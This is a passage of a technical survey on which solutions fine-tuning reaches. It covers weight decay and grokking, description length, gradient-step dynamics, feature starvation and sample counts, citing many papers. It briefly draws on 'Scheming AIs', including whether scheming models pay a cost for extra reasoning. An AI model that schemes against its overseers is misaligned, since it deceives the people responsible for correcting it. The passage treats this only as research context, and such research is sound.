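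The later solution is sometimes worse. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, only three of which affected the answer. The early solution failed on test data, and the late one, which favours using few inputs, scored 100%. When they then made the answer depend a little on every input, the early solution scored 100% and the late one fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call "misgrokking".

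*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) drops the requirement of large starting weights. It assumes that training without weight decay would settle at a finite solution, which rules out separable data with a logistic loss, and that the nearby solutions form a smooth surface. With very weak decay, training first follows almost the same path as without decay. Then, over a time of about 1/λ, the weights move along this surface towards a smaller norm. In the two-weight example, this would carry them from the nearest solution, which relies on C, to the smallest one, which relies mostly on P.

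### Does the norm cause the delay?

Recent papers disagree about how much of grokking the weight norm explains. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) supports the norm explanation by deriving a delay that is inversely proportional to the weight decay λ and proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the memorizing and generalizing norms. At a learning rate of 0.001, generalization took about 12,700 steps with a decay of 0.1 and 2,100 with a decay of 1.0. With a decay of 0.01 or 5.0, none of the ten runs generalized. The formula fits only roughly. A corrected delay that should have been constant fell from 625 to 434 as the decay increased. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) goes further and argues that the norm causes the transition.

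Two papers refute the claim that the norm has to fall for a network to grok. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and with a norm that rises throughout. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and the Euclidean norm again rose as the network generalized. These results don't refute the margin account, in which the norm always rises.

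*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) is harder to reconcile with a norm-based account. Shrinking the weights makes each update larger relative to them, so weight decay acts partly as an increase in the learning rate. Networks generalized quickly and consistently when their weights were repeatedly rescaled to their original norm, which otherwise required strong weight decay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also compared runs with matched norms, and concluded that a change in the network's representations is a more immediate sign of generalization than the norm.

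Weight decay clearly affects when grokking happens, but the case that it does so only through the weight norm has weakened since 2023. Varma and colleagues already considered grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, and suggested that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay.

### A case where every norm grows

That suggestion can't hold for every network, because gradient descent sometimes increases the norm when a much smaller solution exists. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives an example with a 2-by-2 matrix. The top right and bottom left entries are known to be 1, and the bottom right is known to be 0. The top left entry, x, is missing, so any value of x fits the data. By the usual matrix norms, x = 0 gives the smallest solution.

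The model is a product of two or more matrices, which makes it a deep network without nonlinear units. Razin and Cohen start it near zero, with the layers balanced in size, and use infinitesimally small steps.

1. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. Every exact solution has x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1.
2. Training a product of matrices in this way never changes the sign of its determinant. With common random starts, the sign is positive half the time.
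3. If it is positive, x times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. As training pushes that product towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, x has to grow towards infinity.

Every norm of the matrix then grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, while the matrix approaches rank 1, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. Razin and Cohen suggest that training minimizes something like rank instead. The norms grow without limit only if the bottom-right entry is exactly 0, but if it is close to 0, training still ends with a norm far above the smallest possible. Weight decay would eventually stop the growth, so the example is evidence against the norm as a description of gradient descent's own bias, but not as a description of what weight decay does.

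### Weight decay during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning is too short and uses too little weight decay for the norm to matter much. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most language models. Adam's rescaling would distort a norm penalty added to the loss, so at each step AdamW directly subtracts from every weight the learning rate times the decay setting times the weight's own value.

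With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, weight decay removes one millionth of each weight per step. Over 1,000 steps, decay alone shrinks the weights by about 0.1%. Halving them would take about 693,000 steps, and the slow phase that Boursier and colleagues describe would take about a million. In the grokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, the learning rate was 0.001 and the decay 1.0, so decay alone would shrink the weights by 63% over 1,000 steps.

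The decay is also small compared with the other updates. Adam can move a weight by about the learning rate, 0.00001, in one step. For a weight of 0.02, the decay is 500 times smaller. Unlike decay steps, successive gradient steps partly cancel, but this is unlikely to close the gap over a short run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) varied the decay and found a minimal and noisy effect on the fine-tuning loss.

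Weight decay can still influence fine-tuning through its effect on pretraining, which lasts much longer. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. More decay than the usual 0.1 led to better results after fine-tuning, sometimes even when it made the pretrained model worse at predicting text. The extra decay also made the model's representations easier for a linear classifier to separate. A preference for small weights may therefore help determine which features are available for reuse, even if it has little influence on which of them fine-tuning uses.

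With a LoRA adapter, weight decay acts only on the adapter's matrices A and B. If both shrink to zero, the result is the pretrained model rather than a network with zero weights, so the decay is closer to a penalty on parameter distance from the pretrained model.

The penalty isn't exactly on Euclidean distance, however, because half the sum of the squared entries of A and B is only an upper bound on the Euclidean size of the update BA (*GPart*, 2026). For a given update, the smallest possible value of this half-sum is the sum of the update's singular values, so the penalty favours updates that act in few directions. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) found that stronger decay concentrated the update in fewer directions during fine-tuning of GPT-2, an early language model.

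Both matrices shrink, so their product shrinks about twice as fast as either one (shown in *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters*, 2026). LoRA runs also tend to use higher learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.1, an existing update would lose about 4% of its size over 1,000 steps if nothing replenished it. In full fine-tuning, an engineer who wants to pull the weights towards the pretrained model has to add an explicit distance penalty, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) notes that a penalty strong enough to keep every layer close to its pretrained weights tends to make the model fit the new data poorly.

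## Description length

Description length can't be calculated from the weights as easily as distance and norm can, because it is the length of the shortest possible description, and no general method can find that description.

The standard definition of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string or computes a given function. A million zeros have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints them has to contain them. No algorithm can calculate this length for every string, because it would have to determine which shorter programs eventually stop, and this halting problem is unsolvable. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the size of a compressed file or prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues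 used in their experiments.

The length also depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This constant hardly matters for very large objects, but it can easily determine whether a wanted concept has a shorter description than a proxy. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the concept could be 5,000 bits shorter than the proxy in one language and 5,000 bits longer in another without violating the theorem.

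Choosing a language for describing a network's weights amounts to choosing a probability distribution over them. An ideal code describes a setting of the weights with probability p in −log₂ p bits, so more probable settings get shorter descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distribution can be anything, and that this choice determines which solutions count as simple.

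### When the pretrained model is free

The conditional complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given another object as input, not counting the length of that input. In fine-tuning, the input is the pretrained model. Access to the model can't make the shortest program longer, apart from a small constant, because a program can ignore its input. It also can't shorten the program by more than the length of the model's own description, because a program without the model could start by writing the model out.

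Even if the model's own bits are not counted, the description length depends on how a program refers to a feature inside the model. Picking the feature from the list of 1,024 in the two-weight example takes 10 bits. Writing out its direction in a layer with 4,096 units, at 16 bits per unit, takes 65,536 bits. A prompt might specify the feature in a few words. Anyone who argues that the wanted concept is "already there" and therefore takes few bits to specify has to state which of these methods they assume.

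*Scheming AIs* distinguishes two ideas that people often combine under "simplicity". Re-writing simplicity is the length of a program that expresses the network's algorithm in some other language. Parameter simplicity is roughly how few parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers the second because it avoids an arbitrary choice of language and concerns a resource that SGD has to work with.

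A solution can have a short description but need many parameters, or the reverse. A program that repeats an operation 50 times only has to describe it once, but an ordinary transformer may need 50 copies because each layer has separate weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) observes that a network could store an entire text in the digits of a single weight. That network would have only one parameter, but an equivalent program would be as long as the compressed text.

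### How many bits it takes to adapt a language model

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct measurements. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining and later training only brings it out.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The task complexity C(T) is the length of the shortest program whose average score reaches a chosen target, such as 90% of maths problems correct. C(T | θ₀) is the same except that the program can use the pretrained weights θ₀ without counting them towards its length. The difference is the information the model contains about the task. They couldn't measure this difference, because it would require finding the shortest program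 that solves maths problems without a pretrained model. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that C(T | θ₀) is small for many tasks whose C(T) is large.

Their programming language is Python, with all software libraries free. They built three kinds of program.

- A data program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses each batch with the model's help, fine-tunes the model on it, and then answers the test questions. Examples that the model already predicts well take few bits.
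- A parameter program contains the weights of a LoRA adapter, either at 16 bits each or at a lower precision chosen during training.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. It leaves the weights alone.

The length includes only the final program, not the search that produced it. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, where the figure before "B" gives the weights in billions. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), English-to-French translation (FLORES-200), and following checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase" (IFEval). The table gives some of the results for pretrained models. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

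| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | About 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3 7B | Maths | About 625 kilobytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B | Instructions | About 3 megabytes | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | Maths | About 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |

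Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on maths, so a few thousand bits can make a large difference. The Python script, which isn't about the task, takes 2,832 bits in a data program and 3,704 in a prompt program, well over half the length of either of the two shortest programs in the table.

Prompts mostly gave the best results among very short programs, data programs among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. SmolLM3's best program is not short. It takes up 6.2 gigabytes, about the space needed to store 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so it appears to replace the whole model.

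Post-training, the further training done by the models' developers, greatly reduced these lengths and raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%. For the post-trained models, extra length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes), and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for high performance. So little may be enough partly because post-training included data for both maths and instruction following. More generally, a conditional length excludes whatever went into the model it is conditioned on, so the kilobyte does not include the roughly 150 gigabytes of data used in SmolLM3's post-training.

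All these lengths are upper bounds. A 4,358-bit program that scores 72.2% proves that the shortest such program is no longer than 4,358 bits, but it could be much shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining a small data set with a few trained parameters. This didn't improve the results, and they couldn't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest or the method was poor. Upper bounds also can't establish which of two solutions is simpler. If the shortest known program is 5,000 bits for a concept and 4,000 bits for its proxy, the concept may still be simpler.

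Another limitation for the question of reuse is that C(T | θ₀) depends only on scores, so a program that uses the wanted concept and one that uses a proxy are equally good solutions if they score equally well. A short program is evidence that the model contains something useful for the task, but it doesn't show which feature the program uses.

### Does gradient descent prefer short descriptions?

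In one sense, fine-tuning always ends at a solution with a fairly short description, because the training run is itself a description. Given the pretrained model, a program can reproduce the final weights from the training data, the code and the random seed. The largest data set used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues takes about 30 million bits, whereas storing a change of just 1 bit per weight would take about 3 billion bits for their smallest model. But this is true of any solution the run reaches, so it can't explain why training would lead to a concept rather than a proxy.

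A more substantial argument starts with untrained networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. To estimate a function's complexity K, they listed its 128 outputs and measured how well a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the kind used in file compression, could compress the list.

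The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability of a single function but doubles the number of functions, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. By contrast, picking functions uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by using larger random weights in networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer outweighed the greater number of complex functions. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did significantly worse on the other 64 when the target function was simple. Image classifiers that started with larger weights also generalized worse.

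This would tell us little about training if gradient descent had a strong bias of its own. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, compares how often SGD ends at a given function with how often random weights produce that function, counting only random networks that fit the training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. To a first approximation, then, SGD finds simple functions because they occupy more of weight space, and SGD isn't the main source of the bias toward simplicity.

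There are good reasons not to extend this conclusion to fine-tuning a language model. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) tested random networks of many designs and showed that the bias depends on the architecture. ReLU units, layer normalization (which rescales a layer's values to a standard size) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) all biased the networks toward simple functions. Greater depth, large weights with units such as tanh, and multiplying internal values together biased them toward complex ones. Transformers contain components of both kinds. Random transformers produced simple sequences, but how simple depended on the architecture. Teney and colleagues also note that gradient descent can find complex functions that random sampling would almost never find.

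Compressibility is also only a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm can't compress the digits of pi much, although a short program can print them. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which are also proxies.

*Simple versus Short*, a post on the theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks, makes a more theoretical objection. The familiar link between Bayesian simplicity and description length applies to regular models, roughly those where different weights give different functions. Neural networks aren't regular, so a more complicated complexity measure replaces description length. In one setting, this measure favours programs that correct their own errors while running, which needn't be the shortest. It is unknown whether neural network training also favours such programs.

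Perhaps the largest gap is that fine-tuning doesn't start from random weights. Applying the argument to fine-tuning would require evidence that, among the solutions near a pretrained model, those with short conditional descriptions take up the most weight space. Mingard and colleagues don't test this, and they suggest that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from optimizer biases beyond the simplicity bias of random networks.

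### When distance is a description length

For one code, description length is exactly related to distance from the pretrained weights w₀. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a solution w to a receiver who already has w₀.

1. They agree on a code based on a normal distribution centred on w₀, with variance σ² for each weight. Weights close to their pretrained values get short descriptions.
2. The solution still works if every weight is slightly off, so the sender transmits v = w + ε, where ε is random noise, also with variance σ².
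3. The code length for one weight is −ln p(v), where p is the normal distribution around w₀. The receiver can recover the random bits that the sender used to choose the noise, worth −ln q(v), where q is the normal distribution around w. The net cost is therefore the average of ln q(v) − ln p(v). This is the "bits back" argument that Shaw and colleagues use for their own code.
4. The two distributions have the same variance, so everything cancels except [(v − w₀)² − (v − w)²]/2σ². Substituting w + ε for v gives [(w − w₀)² + 2ε(w − w₀)]/2σ².
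5. The noise averages zero, which leaves (w − w₀)²/2σ². Adding up all the weights gives a total cost of

‖w − w₀‖²/2σ² nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. In the two-weight example with a start at (1, −1) and σ = 0.1, the nearest solution, (1.3, −0.1), takes 45 nats to describe, and the smallest, (0.1, 0.3), takes 125. If the code is centred on zero instead of the start, the description length depends on the weight norm and the order reverses, with 85 nats for the first solution and 5 for the second. Parameter distance and weight norm are therefore both description lengths, in different codes. Parameter distance is the conditional one, because its code uses the pretrained weights.

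In the kernel regime with squared error, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest w₀, which also has the shortest description in the code centred on w₀. This is the earlier theorem about distance, expressed in other units, and it has the same limitations. The number of nats isn't very informative by itself, because reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes every solution's description in the example a hundred times as long.

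In other codes, description length need not depend on how far the weights move. At 16 bits per number, the rank-8 LoRA adapter described earlier takes about a million bits. Doubling the size of the update quadruples its length in the Gaussian code but does not change the length of the adapter file. A prompt program has a positive length but does not move the weights. Conversely, a short program can generate a very large, random-looking update from a 32-bit seed.

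Small numbers can also have long descriptions. Abudy and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, so moving a weight from 0.1 (1/10) to 0.02234 (1117/50,000) brings it closer to zero but makes its description longer.

### Short solutions that gradient descent misses

If gradient descent favoured short descriptions in general, it should stay at a short, correct solution when it starts there. Abudy and colleagues tested this with small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. One task was to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They started from a network that solved the task perfectly and trained it with Adam. The description of its weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524. When they penalized the absolute or squared size of the weights, the description still grew, to 5,854 and 5,610 bits respectively.

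These numbers exaggerate how much the network changed, because almost any tiny adjustment to a weight turns a short fraction into a long one. Without a penalty, the network's test loss rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum. With a penalty on squared weights, the test loss of a network for matching parentheses rose from 0.8% to 4.4% above the optimum. A genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that improve a score, however, generally preserved the short solutions or found shorter ones when the score included description length. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, similarly found that the correct solution for one simple language wasn't an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on the weights, but became one when the objective was description length.

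However, adding description length to the objective may not be enough for gradient descent to find a short solution. Shaw and colleagues used such an objective to train transformers to report whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They constructed by hand a solution that took about 870 bits and was 100% accurate on strings longer than those in training. Starting from random weights, gradient descent fit the training data perfectly, but its solution took about 2.8 million bits, scored far worse on the objective, and was 60.4% accurate on the longer strings.

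Gradient descent may reach short solutions more easily from a pretrained model than from random weights, but the existence of a short program doesn't establish that it does. The few thousand bits that adapt Olmo3 32B to school maths prove that a compact solution exists, given the pretrained model. If that program is a prompt, using it involved no gradient steps, and fine-tuning the same model on maths could produce a solution that works quite differently.

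## Number of gradient steps

A rule can have a short description and still take gradient descent a very long time to find. Suppose a rule takes 50 inputs, each zero or one, and reports whether an odd number of three particular inputs are ones. Specifying the three inputs takes about 14 bits. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work on such rules, known as sparse parities. The number of steps needed to learn them grows as a power of the number of inputs, and the exponent is larger when more of the inputs matter.

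### Strong directions first

In a linear model trained on squared error, the training data define a set of perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Each direction has a strength λ, the average squared change in output when the weights move one unit along it. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along that direction by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is small, cutting the error to 1% takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, so the model learns stronger directions first.

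Raising the learning rate can't make a weak direction quick to fit, because training diverges once η exceeds 2/λ for the strongest direction. At the learning rate that fits the strongest direction in a single step, a direction a thousandth as strong needs about 4,600 steps.

The same formula holds in the kernel regime, where the strengths come from the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that the kernels of common architectures are strongly biased toward simple functions at the start of training. A pretrained network has a different kernel, so it may learn different functions quickly.

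In the two-weight example, the wanted concept C took 90 steps and the proxy P took 8 when each weight was trained alone. If both weights train together, each direction is a mixture of the two. Suppose P is inactive on 1% of examples, as in the earlier calculation of sample count, so the only exact solution is (1, 0). One direction, close to (1, 3), has a strength of 9.9. The other, close to (3, −1), exchanges P for C and has a strength of 0.009.

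Gradient descent from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.05 removes 99% of the loss in five steps and brings the weights close to (0.1, 0.3), where P supplies most of the output. C contributes more than P after about 1,300 steps, and cutting the remaining error to 1% takes about 10,200 steps. Although C fits the data better, a run of 1,000 steps would end with a network that mostly uses P. From (1, −1), C would contribute more than P throughout.

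### Plateaus

In a deeper network, the weights multiply each other, so how fast a component grows depends on how large it already is. Suppose its coefficient is the product of two weights, one in each layer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both weights are close to zero, both gradients are too. Zero is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes even though the loss falls in some directions. Near it, the weights grow exponentially, but the loss stays nearly flat (a plateau) until they are fairly large, and then drops rapidly.

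In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why this often happens one component at a time. If all the weights start at around 0.0001, then by the time the strongest component's weights reach 1, those of a component half as strong have only reached about 0.01. The weaker component contributes the product of its weights, about 0.0001, so the network behaves as if it had only the strongest one. It then approaches a second saddle and stays near it until the next component grows. In a ReLU network, each new component can add a kink to the function, and in an attention layer it can add a head.

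Attention layers have plateaus for a different reason. A head's growth depends strongly on its starting size, so the head that starts largest outgrows the others. Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest random starting values are then closer together. Adding units to a linear network has little effect on its plateaus.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed these dynamics only in two-layer networks, though they also observed plateaus in simulations of deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result for the first escape from zero. Along the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value in layer 16 is at least twice as large as any other.

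Fine-tuning doesn't start from weights near zero, and large random weights shorten the plateaus. In a more relevant test, Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights that contained only some of the components it needed, plus a little noise. The loss fell immediately, then reached a plateau before the network learned the rest. When the starting weights had the right number of components, there was only the initial fall. If pretrained networks behave similarly, adjusting an old feature takes far fewer steps than learning a new one, whether the old feature is the wanted concept or a proxy.

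### How one feature starves another

Once a network has learned a quick feature, it may never learn a slower one that is just as useful. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known demonstration, using data sets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. A simple feature separated the two classes with one cut, while each complex feature arranged them in alternating bands and so required several.

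In one test, a network with 2,000 hidden units could use one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Shuffling all the complex features between examples left its ranking of the examples perfect, but shuffling the simple one reduced the ranking to chance. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. Networks still favored the simple feature when it was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, and they scored about 95% on test data.

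Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of cuts, so their results don't directly measure step count. Gradient starvation may link the two measures. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* used this term for frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones.

1. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At a margin of 0, this probability is 50%.
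2. The fast feature grows first and raises the margin of every example that contains it.
3. At a margin of 5, the probability of the wrong answer is 0.7%, so the push is about 75 times weaker.
4. The slow feature's gradient is this push multiplied by its own activation. It shrinks just as much, even though the slow feature predicts the label as well as before.

With squared error, the gradient on the slower feature's weight disappears completely once the fast feature fits the data. Depth makes the effect worse. Suppose each weight in the two-weight network, which has a single training example, becomes a product of two weights, all four start at 0.01 and the steps are very small. When the output reaches the target, C supplies only 0.15% of it, compared with 10% in the original network started from (0, 0). But the starting weights in a deep network can reverse this, because a feature that already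 affects the output can keep a more strongly represented one from being learned. If C's two weights start at 0.5 and P's at 0.01, C supplies 98% of the final output, although P's activation is still three times as large.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that starvation occurs in a simplified network in the kernel regime with two coupled features. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. As a remedy, they proposed penalizing large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the fast feature from producing extreme margins, so the slow one keeps receiving a gradient.

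They tested the remedy on classifying celebrities' hair as blond or dark in photographs, where only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. On coloured digits, the remedy raised accuracy from 24% to 68% on test images where the link between colour and label was reversed. That result is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour predicted the training labels 80–90% of the time and the digits at most 75%, so relying on colour gave a lower training loss however quickly the network learned it.

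A more direct test is to block the fast feature during training. Shah and colleagues also made images that paired a digit with a photo, zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and found that four standard architectures ignored the photo. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on these images in successive rounds, each time blocking the strongest weight directions from earlier rounds. At first, swapping in a photo from the other class caused almost no errors, but in later rounds it caused an error rate of 60% or more. The networks could therefore learn from the photo once the easier directions were blocked. The method didn't work well in larger networks, which seemed to relearn the old features in a rearranged form.

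These networks all learned their features during the experiment. A pretrained model may already have both the fast and slow features, in which case starvation affects how strongly fine-tuning connects each to the output. Pretraining could also make later changes harder. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) hypothesizes that networks trained to a very small loss rely on fewer neurons and may be harder to fine-tune.

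### The order in which language models learn skills

Large language models also learn in a fairly consistent order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights at checkpoints from the first trillion tokens (word pieces) of pretraining. The 91 tasks included copying a word, translating it, and combinations such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

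The tasks emerged in a similar order across four model families with different training data. The rank correlation between pairs of models, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and harder combinations. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both.

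The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can pass that threshold early without being good at the task. The study also can't separate step count from sample count, because more steps in pretraining mean more text. For fine-tuning, the order of emergence is mainly useful as evidence about which features a model is likely to have by a given point in pretraining.

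### A different optimizer can reverse the order

The order in which a network learns features depends on the optimizer as well as the features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with the idealized form of Muon, which moves weak and strong directions by the same amount. In a two-layer linear network started from small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest component first, and escaping each saddle takes time proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the component being learned. With idealized Muon, all components grow at the same rate and a component of strength s is fully learned in time proportional to √s, so the weakest finishes first.

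They also trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. The network relied mainly on the digit for longer with SGD, while with Muon it began using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. But when the pixel was bright enough, SGD did worse than Muon on digits without it, so which optimizer better avoids a proxy depends on how strong the proxy is. Muon also doesn't always pick up the slower feature. In the experiments with digits and photos, networks trained with Muon still ignored the photo.

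Faster training can even make a network less likely to learn a reusable representation. In another test by Dragutinović and colleagues, a network had to connect seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output through a shared layer, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. The same rule applied to all 49. SGD found a shared representation that also worked on the unseen pairings. Idealized Muon reduced the training loss faster and fitted the training data equally well, but it memorized the 14 pairings separately and did badly on the rest.

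### What else "speed" can mean

Step count is easy to confuse with three other quantities.

- **Computation per forward pass** is the work a network does to produce an output. *Scheming AIs* uses "speed" in this sense when it asks whether schemers are at a disadvantage because they have to do extra reasoning. A standard transformer does the same number of operations per token whatever its weights are, although some solutions need more layers or write out longer reasoning. A solution can take few steps to learn and still need a lot of computation to run.
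- **Wall-clock time** is the number of steps multiplied by the time each one takes. Muon became popular largely because it trained a small language model in less wall-clock time. Larger batches often reduce the number of steps, but each step takes longer.
- **The pace at which the loss falls** may reveal little about a particular feature. In the example with 1% disagreement, the loss fell by 99% in five steps, but C took 1,300 steps to overtake P. In the parity experiments, the networks made gradual progress while the loss showed no sign of it.

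### Steps and distance

Step count does put a limit on parameter distance. The straight line between two points is never longer than a path between them, so

‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ the sum of the lengths of all T steps

With sign descent and a learning rate of 0.00001, no weight can move more than 0.01 in 1,000 steps, so a solution that requires some weight to change by 0.05 takes at least 5,000 steps to reach. For Adam, the limit is approximate, because an isolated large gradient can produce a step several times the learning rate.

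The actual distance is usually much smaller than the limit. For a weight of 0.02, the limit of 0.01 is half the weight's size, whereas the short fine-tuning runs described earlier moved the weights by between 0.1% and 8% overall. Much of the difference arises because steps in opposite directions cancel. If each of the 1,000 steps went up or down at random, a weight would typically end up about 0.0003 from where it started.

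The steps of plain gradient descent vary in length, but a similar limit applies if the learning rate is small enough that each step lowers the loss by at least half the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. The distance moved is then at most √(2 × learning rate × number of steps × total fall in the loss), so a run that moves far must take many steps or reduce the loss a lot.

A solution can take a long time to reach even when it is nearby. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the growth of attention heads with a single weight v that grows at a rate of v². Suppose v starts at 0.001, the solution is at 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. Getting from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 99,000 steps, and covering the remaining 0.9 takes about 900. Starting at 0.0001 instead barely changes the distance but raises the total to about a million steps. By contrast, a weight in a linear model with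 a strength of 1 and the same learning rate could start 100 units from its solution and cover 99 of them in about 460 steps.

Sign descent would reach the solution at 1 in about 100 steps, because its step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size. But with small batches, random differences between examples may determine the gradient's sign on a plateau, and then most of the steps cancel out.

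## Number of training examples

A training run can have many more steps than examples, or far fewer. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes over them (epochs), divided by the batch size (the number of examples used in each step). Extra passes add steps but reuse the same examples, so they provide no new evidence. With 1,000 examples, one pass at a batch size of 1 takes 1,000 steps, and 15 passes at a batch size of 32 take about 470.

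Sample count can also mean three different numbers:

- the examples needed to fit a behaviour at all
- the examples needed to rule out a rival that also fits
- the examples needed before a solution that predicts better, but takes more bits to describe, beats a cheaper one.

### Fitting a behaviour

One example can be enough to fit a behaviour. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained small networks from random weights for 3,000 steps on a single example, with a string of a's as input and an equally long string of b's as output, then tested them on inputs of other lengths. When the training string had 40 letters, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) matched the length of the input in all 100 runs. Transformers and convolutional networks fitted the same example, but in over 90% of runs they gave the memorized output whatever the input length. When the training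 string had only 10 letters, the LSTM never learned to match the input's length. So the architecture and the length of the training string determined which rule the network learned, even though every rule fitted the one example.

The best-known result about pretrained language models comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers, using 15 passes and a batch size of 32. People rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis on this basis. The result is now mostly of historical interest, since the comparison models are from April 2023 and Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since measured the same effect in bits.

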